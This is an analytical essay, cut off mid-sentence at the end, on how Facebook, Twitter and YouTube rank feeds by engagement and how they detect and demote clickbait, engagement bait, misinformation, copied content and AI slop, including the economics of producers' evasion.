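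Whom people follow may affect the quality and partisanship of their feeds more than ranking does. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) covers the 2022 US midterm elections, just before major changes at the company. The ranked feed changed how much low-quality information people saw and how partisan their feeds were, but these effects were small compared with the differences between users with different political networks. Ranking also influences whom people follow, though, so some of those differences could be indirect effects of ranking.

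Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, looked for the part of X's ranking that helps tweets linking to unreliable websites. They rebuilt the 2023 version of the ranking and ran it in a simulation fitted to tweets about the 2024 US election. Tweets linking to unreliable sites did not necessarily get more total engagement. Among tweets with the same total, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with unreliable tweets, compared with 46.4% for reliable ones. Unreliable tweets depended more on likes and retweets, which take a single click. The value function adds up all types of engagement, so enough likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. In the simulation, changing the function's weights did little to reduce the exposure of unreliable tweets and sometimes increased it.

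Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of slow, thoughtful engagement. That is doubtful, since BuzzFeed's post about white people drew thousands of comments from people arguing. The simulation also can't show how X's current feed affects real users. But the difference in replies comes from real tweets, and it suggests that two posts with the same amount of engagement can differ in reliability.

Platforms can change their feeds quickly, so an audit of Facebook from 2020 would be a poor guide to its feed in 2023 or 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks reactions to 40 news organisations and 21 other pages. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78%, with especially large falls for low-quality sources, while reactions to the other pages rose. After Facebook stopped suppressing news in 2025, reactions to news increased again,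 particularly for low-quality sources. The data end on 13 February 2025, so they cover only a few weeks of the rebound. They also count reactions instead of views, so they measure exposure only indirectly.

### Facebook's own findings

Facebook had much more data than outside researchers, including the engagement its models predicted for each post. In a 2019 internal analysis, the company compared these predictions with its own quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues report that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality. They don't say how much more likely, and the result depends on how Facebook defined quality.

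Another internal analysis, from 2020, used survey answers about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. This is evidence about reach, which depends on more than engagement. "Bad for the world" is also ambiguous, because a user might choose it for an accurate report of a massacre even if they were glad to have read the report.

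In 2018 Zuckerberg described a more direct conflict between engagement and users' own judgements. He wrote that people engage more with posts that come closer to the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". If he is right, some posts get more engagement even though users say they dislike them, as critics of revealed preference would expect. Cunningham and colleagues quote the claim without any figures, so it doesn't show how large the conflict is.

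Workshop participants from other platforms reported similar patterns, and many had found that engagement and quality were negatively related, though not everywhere. The negative relationship was stronger for shares than for other kinds of engagement, especially when posts had passed through long chains of reshares. Several participants also found it stronger for politics and health. This fits the Twitter audit, where users preferred the personalised timeline overall but not its political tweets. Because most posts are about other topics, an average across all posts could make engagement look harmless.

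### Facebook's most-viewed posts

Since 2021 Facebook has published lists of the 20 posts and 20 links that reached the most US users each quarter. In *The Integrity Institute's Analysis of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report*, Allen (2022) checked them against four basic standards. An item failed if he couldn't find a named person responsible for it, if its producer mainly reused other people's content, if a network of pages or groups was spamming it, or if it broke Facebook's rules. Cunningham and colleagues report that 60–80% of the posts from 2021 and 2022 failed at least one check. Allen found that the share of top posts and links that failed rose from 65% to 85% during 2021.

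Part of this rise came from Facebook's decisions about what to promote. Earlier in 2021, it had boosted links from UNICEF and US health authorities, which easily passed. By the end of the year, those links had disappeared from the lists, and Facebook was adding short Instagram videos to people's feeds, most of them from anonymous accounts. The share of top items from anonymous accounts rose from 5% to 45% within six months.

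Facebook disputed that the lists were still poor a year later. Stepanov (2022), in *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022*, claimed that content quality had demonstrably improved, and by the company's internal measures the top lists had no low-quality content left. Allen, in *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3*, agreed that items known to break the rules had gone, apart from one link he suspected of doing so, but most of the top items still failed his checks. Known rule-breaking items had made up 17.5% of the top content in the previous quarter, according to Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022*. The two sides were partly using different definitions of quality, and Facebook had not published its own.

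The suspect link shows how an item can do well in the feed while giving users a bad experience. People who opened it directly saw a gallery of 20 pictures without adverts, but those who came from Facebook were sent to another website, with one to four adverts between each pair of pictures. Allen estimated that the site could earn about 20 cents from a visitor who looked at the whole gallery, enough to pay Facebook pages several cents for each click they sent.

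Other items fail the checks without doing users much harm. A copied joke may be as funny as the original, even though the copier has taken its author's audience. The checks measure how producers treat each other and whether users can know who is behind a post more than they measure whether people enjoyed it.

The most-viewed posts also accounted for less than a tenth of a percent of all content viewed, and 57% of the posts people saw came from friends or family, according to WHYY's *Facebook reveals most viewed posts to rebut claims it’s rife with disinformation*. Allen acknowledges that lists of top posts aren't representative, but sees them as a sign of what the feed rewards. He suggested that Facebook instead release a weekly random sample of 10,000 views of public posts.

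The evidence on Facebook is also less independent than it looks, because several of the findings come from one person's work. Allen wrote both the 2019 analysis of predicted engagement and the report on Kosovo and North Macedonia, co-founded the Integrity Institute, and is one of Cunningham's co-authors. This overlap doesn't make any of the findings wrong.

### What happens when a feed becomes chronological

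During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months and left others with the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The chronological feeds contained more content from untrustworthy sources, whereas we would expect less if ranking by engagement promoted bad content. The table uses figures from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), and Cunningham and colleagues' figures for time spent.

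| Measure | Usual share of the feed, Facebook | Change in chronological feed, Facebook | Usual share of the feed, Instagram | Change in chronological feed, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Political content | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |
| Time spent | | −20% | | −10% |

The changes are relative, so the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%. People also spent less time there. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, they would still see more posts from untrustworthy sources in total, about 3.5 among 80 posts instead of 2.6 among 100.

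Ranking increased uncivil posts on Facebook, which fits the Twitter audit's finding that ranking amplified angry tweets. A ranked feed can therefore contain more reliable information and more rudeness at the same time. This may be because Facebook's quality scores detected untrustworthy sources better than rudeness, but the experiment didn't test this.

Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2022 paper found that these users had about an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" posts and saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If the 8% refers to the share of posts they saw, they would have seen about a third fewer abusive posts in total. Whether the chronological feed was worse for them depends on which matters more, the share or the total.

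The drop in use is some of the best evidence for revealed preference. If the ranked feed attracted people mainly by tricking them, its advantage should shrink as they learned to recognise the tricks. Yet on Twitter the difference in use was still large after years. In a Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. But impulse could also explain a lasting difference, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model moreish content can lengthen visits indefinitely.

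### Why the chronological results don't clear engagement

Facebook and Twitter ranked their feeds using quality scores as well as engagement predictions, and a chronological feed uses neither.

In a hypothetical example, 4 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, and ranking by engagement alone would raise this to 8. If the platform also uses quality scores to replace 6 of those 8 with ordinary posts, 2 remain. Someone comparing the finished feed with the chronological one would see the share halve and might credit engagement ranking, even though engagement ranking alone would have doubled it.

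The experiments show that Facebook's whole ranking, as it stood in late 2020, gave people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but they don't isolate the effect of the engagement terms. A third group with the engagement terms but no quality scores would have helped to isolate it. Facebook came close to running that test when it removed some of its quality terms for a group of users.

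A chronological feed has its own bias towards whoever posts most often, because frequent posters are more likely to have something recent. A page that copies 50 articles a day takes up far more space than a local newspaper that publishes five. Some of the extra untrustworthy content may therefore have come from pages that simply posted a lot.

The people in the experiments weren't typical users either. Those who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user. Exposure to untrustworthy content is also very uneven. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, found that the average user saw relatively little of it. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of it. For the most exposed 2.5%,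 untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Even if a change is small on average, it could be large for these users.

None of this seems to have changed people's views within three months. The chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In another part of the 2020 project, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from some users' feeds. This cut exposure by about 70%, according to UTS, but did not change any of the ten outcomes on each platform, which included belief in false claims. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) cautions that such experiments rest on assumptions that can easily fail for society-wide effects. A null result for attitudes also doesn't show whether people spent their time well.

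### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook changed the ranked feed during Guess and colleagues' experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to reduce the spread of material such as false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these measures made the ranked feed look better than it normally was.

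In a separate Meta dataset of views of news links, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than before. They conclude that the measures may account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues found.

In the experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout, it would have been roughly 78 without them, still 22% less than in the chronological feed. To explain the whole difference, the measures would need to have cut untrustworthy content by an average of 41% over the experiment.

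This calculation mixes two definitions. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news websites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by any user with at least two reports against them. The drop also began more than five weeks into the experiment, so applying it to the whole period probably exaggerates its effect. But false stories may have surged around the election, in which case the 24% understates the measures' effect. The criticism therefore casts doubt on the size of the result, but probably not on its direction.

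*Science*, which had published the paper, took the criticism seriously. It said in an editorial that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers from the 2020 project explicitly mentioned the measures. But Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking might have given different results, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge this.

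Both sides' evidence suggests that a platform can reduce untrustworthy content through ranking. Outsiders don't know exactly when most of the emergency changes took effect or what each one did to the feed, so they can't tell which ones worked. They also can't know whether a platform under study is behaving as it usually does.

### Posts shown and posts available

Quality scores also distort comparisons among posts in a ranked feed. Researchers usually see only the posts selected for the feed, and that selection can itself create a correlation between engagement and quality.

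Suppose a pool of 400 posts contains 100 that are both engaging and good, 100 that are only engaging, 100 that are only good, and 100 that are neither. The feed shows all of them except the last 100.

| Kind of post | In the pool | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging and good | 100 | 100 |
| Engaging and poor | 100 | 100 |
| Dull and good | 100 | 100 |
| Dull and poor | 100 | 0 |

In the pool, half of the engaging posts and half of the dull posts are poor, so engagement is unrelated to quality. Among the posts shown, half of the engaging ones are still poor, but none of the dull ones are. An analyst who studied only this feed would conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse. This happens because the feed shows dull posts only if they are good but shows engaging posts regardless of quality.

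Conversely, if engaging posts really are worse but the platform removes nearly all the bad ones, the remaining posts may show little or no link between engagement and quality. Correlations in a feed can therefore exaggerate or hide the conflict between the two, depending on how the platform combines them.

This affects how much we can conclude from the 2019 Facebook result. Facebook also predicts engagement for posts it doesn't show, so its staff could have examined the whole pool, but the published accounts don't make clear whether they did. The participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop knew about the problem and still thought the evidence was often sufficient to show a real negative relationship. Many of them had worked with data that outsiders can't check.

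Allen's proposed random sample of views would be much more representative than a list of 20 posts, but it would still contain only posts already selected by the ranking. A platform could avoid this problem by having people rate a random sample of candidate posts before the ranking runs, then comparing their ratings with predicted engagement. It would need to do this separately for politics and health, where engagement and benefit to users seem to conflict most, because a sample dominated by family photographs could easily miss the conflict.

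## Does detecting and demoting manipulated content work?

A misleading headline usually doesn't break a platform's rules, so platforms seldom remove clickbait. Instead, they try to detect it and rank it lower. This can fail if the detector misses a post, or if the post still reaches many people despite its lower score. Facebook has described how it built several of its detectors, but it has published much less about how well they work.

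### Facebook's clickbait classifiers

In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced a ranking change to reduce clickbait on Facebook. One early rule demoted posts that people clicked on but quickly came back from. A quick return is a reasonable sign of disappointment, though someone who only wanted a football score also comes back quickly. The rule also couldn't demote a post until enough people had clicked on it.

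Peysakhovich and Hendrix, in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, describe a classifier that Facebook added in 2016 to judge the headline itself. Staff first labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait, considering whether each withheld information needed to understand what the article was about and whether it exaggerated the article. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet" withholds the name, while "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates. Team members checked each other's labels. The system then looked for phrases that were common in clickbait headlines but not in others, much as many email spam filters do.

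A simple filter of this kind compares how often a phrase appears in clickbait and in other headlines. In an invented example, 5% of headlines are clickbait, so the odds that any one headline is clickbait are 1 to 19. If "you'll never believe" is 100 times as common in clickbait as in other headlines, a headline containing it has odds of 100 to 19, a probability of 84%. Other phrases in the headline raise or lower the odds further, and the result can serve as a clickbait score.

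In 2016 Facebook used the classifier to find pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and demoted links from them. A page that stopped posting clickbait would get its reach back, which gave producers a reason to change their headlines. But the policy missed pages that posted clickbait only occasionally, and it demoted an offending page's honest links along with its clickbait.

*New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) describes how Facebook refined the system the next year. Facebook began to score individual posts as well as pages and domains. It also used hundreds of thousands of labelled headlines to replace the single clickbait signal with separate signals for withholding information and for exaggeration. The two faults share little vocabulary. For example, "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS" withholds what she saw, while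 a headline that calls ginger tea the secret to everlasting youth exaggerates without withholding anything. A month later, Facebook also limited the reach of people who frequently posted links to clickbait, according to Reuters' *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017).

A classifier that relies on phrases needs new examples for each language. Facebook extended the clickbait demotion to Russian, Turkish, Hindi and several other languages in July 2018, and to Indonesian and Bengali that December. By then, clickbait and fake news sites had displaced legitimate publishers at the top of Facebook in Myanmar, but Babu and colleagues don't mention Burmese among the added languages, though their list may be incomplete.

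Neither Peysakhovich and Hendrix nor Babu and colleagues report how much clickbait the classifiers found, how often the classifiers were wrong or how much reach the demoted posts lost. Even a low error rate can affect many legitimate headlines, because most headlines aren't clickbait. If 50 headlines in 1,000 are clickbait, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will demote 45 headlines that are clickbait and about 48 that aren't. Bilton (2017) expected the changes to worry publishers whose definition of clickbait differed from Facebook's.

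A platform can limit the damage from errors by demoting doubtful cases less. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, the size of a demotion may depend on the system's confidence and how often the person has broken the rules. But skilled producers write headlines that are hard to classify, so their posts may be demoted the least.

### Advert-heavy websites and pleas for likes

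In May 2017 Facebook also began to demote links according to the website they led to. Lin and Guo (2017) explain in *Reducing Links to Low-Quality Web Page Experiences* that staff reviewed hundreds of thousands of linked web pages to find those with little substance and many disruptive, shocking or malicious adverts. Facebook then trained a model to recognise similar pages, ranked posts linking to them lower, and could refuse to run those posts as adverts. In October 2018 it extended the demotion to sites that mainly copied articles from elsewhere.

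Lin and Guo wrote that the change would reduce the economic incentives of financially motivated spammers. The change suited this aim because a producer who removes adverts to avoid demotion loses income, whereas rewording a headline costs almost nothing. A copied story that cost $1 and earned $5 from 1,000 visits would make a $4 profit. If fewer adverts cut those earnings to $2, the profit would fall to $1, even if Facebook never demoted the story.

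Some producers kept their adverts by showing them only to visitors who arrived from Facebook, so a checker that arrived any other way saw a page without adverts. Allen calls this "cloaking", and the picture gallery on Facebook's 2022 most-viewed list used it.

By February 2017, Facebook was already trying to identify pages that asked for likes and shares. *Facebook Tries to Determine What an Authentic News Story Looks Like* (Ingram, 2017) describes a model trained on pages that posted spam or tried to game the feed in this way. One of its signals was how often people hid a page's posts. Ingram points out that people are unlikely to hide a false story that agrees with their politics, so the signal would miss much political fake news.

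That December, Facebook began to demote individual posts containing engagement bait. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, give "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" as an example. Staff had labelled hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to detect engagement bait. Pages that used the tactic repeatedly would lose more reach, but Facebook phased this in over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt. Posts asking for travel tips, donations to a cause or help finding a missing child were exempt.

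The first version covered only posts in English. During 2018 Facebook added more than 20 languages and then began demoting comments that contained engagement bait. In January 2019 it began demoting videos with engagement bait in the soundtrack. Silverman and Huang don't explain why Facebook made the changes in this order, but a producer whose written plea no longer works in a post has an obvious reason to move it to a comment or say it in a video.

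The demotion also left a large gap because it applied only to posts that asked for a reaction. A provocative claim that made no such request could still collect the long comments that Facebook's 2018 ranking valued highly. Even among posts that did ask, some still spread widely. Years later, Meta's lists of most-viewed posts regularly included ones that told people to comment "amen" or solve a simple sum, according to Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem*.

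### What happened in the long-run tests

Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms than everyone else's. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results of this "minimal integrity holdout", drawing on leaked documents and a book by Jeff Horwitz. Turning off the terms for clickbait and advert-heavy sites had the biggest effect. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and viewed around 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active.

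In a launch test of one or two weeks, removing these terms would probably have looked like a small success. The later result matters more to a platform that wants to retain users. It also suggests that people were reacting more to deception than to impulse, since content that simply left people wanting more might have kept the group more active indefinitely.

Because Facebook assigned users at random, the missing quality terms are the likely cause of the difference. But Facebook tested several terms together, so the result can't show how much the clickbait term contributed in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the decline after two years, and lower activity is only indirect evidence that users were worse off.

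Like Facebook's 2018 holdout, the test leaves out changes in what producers post. If Facebook had removed the terms for everyone, producers would have had more reason to make clickbait, so the long-run loss would probably have been larger.

YouTube ran a similar test on what its staff called "trashy" videos. Claims Journal's *Google's Secret 'Trashy Video' AI Cleans Up YouTube Homepage* (2019) describes a classifier that used viewers' reports of misleading or sensational videos, likes, dislikes and how long people kept watching. A Google spokeswoman said the company had tested a clickbait classifier in 2015 and introduced it widely in 2016. It looked for titles and thumbnails that misrepresented the video, among other things.

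Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% three weeks after YouTube lowered the scores of trashy or tabloid-style videos. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. YouTube itself reports only an increase, of 0.5% over two and a half months, from demoting salacious or tabloid-type content. The two accounts are compatible if they describe the same test at different times, with an early loss followed by a gain of about the same size.

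The recovery suggests that some people watched more once YouTube's homepage had fewer such videos. It doesn't show whether they were better off, or whether demoting milder exaggeration would also have increased watch time. The company later told marketers that watch time on its homepage and app had grown tenfold in three years, but little of that can be due to the classifier if the measured gain was around half a percent. People were also moving to smartphones and opening the app directly.

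Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that in Facebook's other experiments, demoting engagement bait, links to advert farms, copied content, and headlines that withhold information or exaggerate also usually increased long-run retention. He gives no figures, so the size of the gains and the number of exceptions are unclear.

### Demotion after a fact-check

Catching a false story with a plain headline requires someone to check whether it is true. From 2016, Facebook paid outside fact-checking organisations to do this. Their staff chose posts to rate, including ones that users or Facebook's systems had flagged. Facebook then demoted the posts rated false, looked for copies and added warning labels.

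Checking takes time, and a post gets much of its audience early. If a false story would bring a website 1,000 visits, and 500 of them happen before the story is rated, a demotion that cuts the remaining visits by 90% still leaves the site with 550, a reduction of only 45%. At $5 per thousand visits, the adverts earn $2.75, which is still a profit if the story cost $1 to post.

Fact-checkers also can't check every false story, because it may take hours to establish that something never happened and only minutes to invent it. Software that finds copies applies each rating to many posts, and penalties for repeat offenders reduce the reach of stories that nobody has checked. But if a fact-checker wrongly rates a story false, the system can demote every copy of it and count the rating toward a penalty on other stories from the same source.

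A fault in Facebook's ranking gives a rough idea of how much its demotions reduced views of misinformation. From October 2021 to March 2022, views of debunked misinformation rose by up to 30%, according to Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months*. Staff called the fault a "massive ranking failure" that affected as much as half of all feed views.

If the fault switched demotion off for everyone, a 30% rise would mean that demotion normally cut views by 23%. If it did so for half of all views and left the rest unchanged, views in the affected half would have risen by 60%, which would mean that demotion normally cut them by about 38%. The true effect could be larger if the fault only weakened demotion, or smaller if the system promoted posts it should have demoted, as Carpenter (2022) describes in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to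 manage*. An unrelated surge in false stories would also distort the estimate.

The fault also lasted about six months before staff fixed it. A demotion can stop working without users noticing, because they can't see where a post would otherwise have ranked.

YouTube applies human judgements more broadly. Evaluators rate videos and channels for accuracy, deception, intolerance and potential harm, with help from experts such as doctors on medical subjects. A model trained on their ratings then scores all other videos. YouTube can therefore demote a new video about a false cancer cure before anyone has checked it, though the score is based on how closely the video resembles others rather than on a check of its claim.

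YouTube reports that in 2019 this approach cut US watch time on "borderline" videos by 70% where the viewer arrived through a recommendation and didn't subscribe to the channel. Borderline videos come close to breaking YouTube's rules, and include some misinformation. The company used its own definition of borderline to measure the fall, and may not have counted videos that its classifier missed. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) points out that people could still reach the videos through links on other sites, so the fall in watch time from recommendations doesn't show how much demotion reduces their overall spread.

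### The end of fact-checking in the United States

In January 2025, Meta announced that in the United States it would replace third-party fact-checking with Community Notes, which users write, and stop demoting posts because of fact-checks. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta also argued that the programme had become a tool for censorship. Fact-checking organisations replied that they followed published standards of impartiality and only rated posts, while Meta decided what to do with them. Meta kept the programme in other countries at the time.

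To test whether fact-checkers are politically biased, researchers could give politically mixed groups a random sample of the checked posts, without the ratings, and see whether the groups disagreed with the fact-checkers more often about one side's posts. This would be more informative than counting how many of each party's posts were rated false, which wouldn't settle the question because one party's supporters may share more false stories. The test would also need a sample of posts the fact-checkers had passed over, because even accurate ratings could be unfair if they mostly chose to examine one side's claims.

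The argument that demotion is censorship is about who should decide what people see, so more accurate detection wouldn't answer it. A demoted post remains available, but its author may lose most of the audience without knowing why. On the other hand, any ranking makes some posts hard to find, and when a false story reaches millions of people because the feed ranks posts by predicted clicks, the platform has done a lot to spread it.

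Platforms' fear of judging what is true had already shaped their classifiers. Cunningham writes that in 2020 Facebook told engineers working on the feed to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and refer only to users' preferences. Platforms also often demote a pattern of engagement, such as a certain kind of sharing, because it is more common among false or hostile posts. This may also demote harmless posts that spread in the same way. Platforms would be more accurate if they combined the pattern with other evidence in a classifier and demoted the posts it identified. Cunningham thinks they avoid this partly because they don't want to appear to be judging content.

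The end of the US programme removed one penalty for people who invent stories for money, and the US is the most valuable advertising market. They can now avoid most of the demotions described here by using plain headlines, making up original stories and running a tolerable website.

### Rules against spam and copied content

Since 2025 Meta has concentrated more on spam and copying, which it can penalise without deciding whether a story is true. Engadget reports that Meta's measures that year reduced the reach of accounts that posted long, distracting captions or captions unrelated to the picture, and stopped those accounts from earning money from Facebook. Meta also said it would reduce the visibility of comments from networks that faked engagement, and remove pages that existed to inflate reach.

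In March 2026 Meta clarified what it counts as original. According to The Indian Express' *Meta unveils new Facebook tools to help creators report copycat content*, original content includes anything a creator films or produces directly, as well as short videos that reuse other people's material but add something new, such as analysis or information. Copies with small changes, such as a border or a caption, still count as unoriginal, and Facebook reduces their reach.

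Limiting the spread of unoriginal content addresses the main tactic of the page networks in Kosovo and North Macedonia. Facebook employees had proposed limiting reshares of such content years earlier. Time reports that they expected no loss of logins or of likes on other posts, but gave the plan lower priority after Zuckerberg's feedback.

Meta claims that views of original content on Facebook, and time spent watching it, about doubled in the second half of 2025 compared with the same period in 2024. The company counted these views itself, and a doubling doesn't show that copying declined, because Facebook may have shown people more video of every kind. If views of original videos rose from 10 billion to 20 billion while views of all videos rose from 50 billion to 100 billion (invented figures), the original share would have stayed at 20%. A better measure would be the share of views going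 to copied posts, using the same definition in both years.

Meta also took down 20 million accounts in 2025 and links this to a 33% fall in reports of accounts impersonating large creators. The fall is somewhat better evidence because the reports come from outside the company. But it provides little evidence about small creators, or about pages that copy posts without pretending to be their author.

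AI slop doesn't clearly break these rules. A generated picture of a saint made of vegetables isn't a copy if nobody has posted it before, and the operator could also claim to have produced it directly. Facebook can still penalise the page for spam, misleading captions or fake engagement, and it can demote a generated picture that closely copies someone else's. Engadget noted that Meta's 2025 announcement didn't mention AI slop.

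Rules against copying could increase the amount of slop. Page operators had little reason to generate pictures while copying worked, but once Facebook demotes copies, they can comply by generating a new picture for 2 cents.

YouTube's rules have much the same gap. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that YouTube has limited payments for AI-generated imitations of other creators' videos, which again targets copying. AIR Media-Tech, a business that works with YouTube channels, reports in *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* that YouTube's feed of short videos began to favour original ones on 1 October 2026. That change is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

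Snapchat has gone further and, according to Hutchinson, will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of public videos. This rule targets slop directly, but it also excludes good AI-generated videos and depends on Snapchat being able to recognise which videos are AI-generated. A producer might get round it by adding a few seconds of real footage. Pinterest instead lets users choose to see less AI-generated content, so people who like it can keep seeing it.

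### Why detectors get worse

Producers can evade a classifier trained on past posts by changing how they write new ones. This is easiest when the classifier depends on particular phrases. For example, "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS" could become "One woman's surprising discovery in her living room", which withholds just as much information without the usual phrases. Facebook can label the new style and retrain the classifier, but the producer earns money in the meantime.

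Writing many headlines for one story, as Upworthy's editors did, also helps a producer get past a classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of a producer's headlines, and the producer writes 25 for one story. If each headline has an independent chance of escaping, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Real headlines for the same story would resemble each other, so the probability would be lower.

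A producer can escape a penalty on a domain by moving to a new one. Gizmodo's list of leaked Facebook documents includes a 2021 warning that certain demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because the system relied on web addresses. A system that flags the address of a false story may miss the same text at a new address. It may also demote a post that links to the story to criticise it.

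Generative AI makes both rewording and copying harder to detect. An operator can ask for 100 differently worded versions of an article, and software that looks for matching text may treat them as unrelated. In recent tests, detectors of AI-written text have generally done well on text from models similar to those they were trained on, but worse on text from newer models, short passages and text that someone has edited or paraphrased. This limits their usefulness for posts and headlines, which are short and whose authors have a reason to edit them.

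Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify deceptive content, because an honest shopkeeper may use AI to write an advert and a liar may write by hand. Detecting clickbait still requires comparing the headline with the article, and language models may help because they can process both at little cost. Paid staff produced many of the labels for earlier classifiers, and participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop expected generative AI to make such judgements cheaper and faster. A platform could then retrain its classifiers more often and introduce them sooner in languages it had neglected.

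It is hard to say whether producers or platforms gain more from this. Producers need only one version that works, while a platform must classify every post without penalising too many honest ones. But a platform can see all the posts and accounts, so it can detect, for example, that 300 new pages share a website or publish in the same minute. Operators can disguise individual articles more easily than such patterns.

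### How much does a platform need to catch?

A demotion doesn't have to stop every post to drive producers out. It has to reduce their income below their costs. If each post would earn the same amount without a demotion, the average profit is:

profit per post = income × (1 − share caught × cut in reach) − cost

The profit disappears when the share of such posts that is caught, multiplied by the cut in their reach, exceeds 1 − (cost ÷ income). With an income of $5 and a cost of $1, this threshold is 80%. A detector that catches 90% of the posts and cuts their reach by 90% just passes it, at 81%.

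If the cost falls to 5 cents, the product has to exceed 99%. The table shows the effect of cheaper posts, including a picture that costs 2 cents, when income stays at $5.

| Cost of a post | Share caught × cut in reach must exceed | Cut in reach needed if the detector catches 90% | Profit per post if both are 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 80% | 89% | −$0.05 |
| $0.05 | 99% | Impossible | $0.90 |
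| $0.02 | 99.6% | Impossible | $0.93 |

A demotion large enough to make the copied story unprofitable still leaves a profit of 90 cents on the post that costs 5 cents to make. Without the demotion, that profit would be $4.95, so some operators would probably leave for better-paid work. Others could make up the loss by posting five or six times as much.

Reducing a post's reach is harder than reducing its score. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook hobbled team tasked with stemming harmful content*, an internal report of October 2019 warned that demoting harmful content by 90% would have little effect when other parts of the ranking had amplified it hundreds of times. A post scoring 200 times the usual level would still score 20 times the usual level after the demotion and could stay near the top of the feed. The report's author blamed different teams for writing code that sometimes conflicted.

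Penalties on whole pages can work with much weaker detectors. Suppose the system catches half of all posts, and a page loses all its reach the first time it is caught. The operator can then expect one successful post, which earns $5, before the first failure. At $1 a post, the two posts cost $2, leaving a profit of $3. At 5 cents a post, the profit is $4.90. The operator will give up if starting another page with a similar audience costs more than the profit.

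By this reasoning, how easily an operator can replace a page matters more than how easily it can produce posts. The 99% threshold applies to an operator who can keep posting from the same page after each demotion. If the platform penalizes the whole page, a detector that catches half the posts may be enough, provided that new pages take time or money to establish. But Facebook recommends posts to people who don't follow the page, so a new page can find an audience almost at once. Strict page penalties also make detection errors more harmful to honest publishers. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest posts, a newspaper posting 50 articles a day would probably lose its reach within a few days, so a platform would have to require several offences before penalizing a page or offer a quick appeal.

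## Can other signals replace or correct engagement?

Clickbait detectors adjust a post's score after it has been computed from engagement predictions. A platform can also change what it predicts and rank posts by a signal that is harder to fake than a click. Platforms have tried watch time, survey answers, complaints, a website's standing outside the feed, and approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Producers can optimize for any of these too, but some are hard to improve without making a better post.

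### From clicks to watch time

For years YouTube recommended videos by how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened this to suggesting a television programme because many people briefly flipped to its channel. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, gives an example in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They might try several such videos, and the system counted each click as a success.

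On 15 March 2012, YouTube began to rank mainly by watch time. In its simplest form, such a score is:

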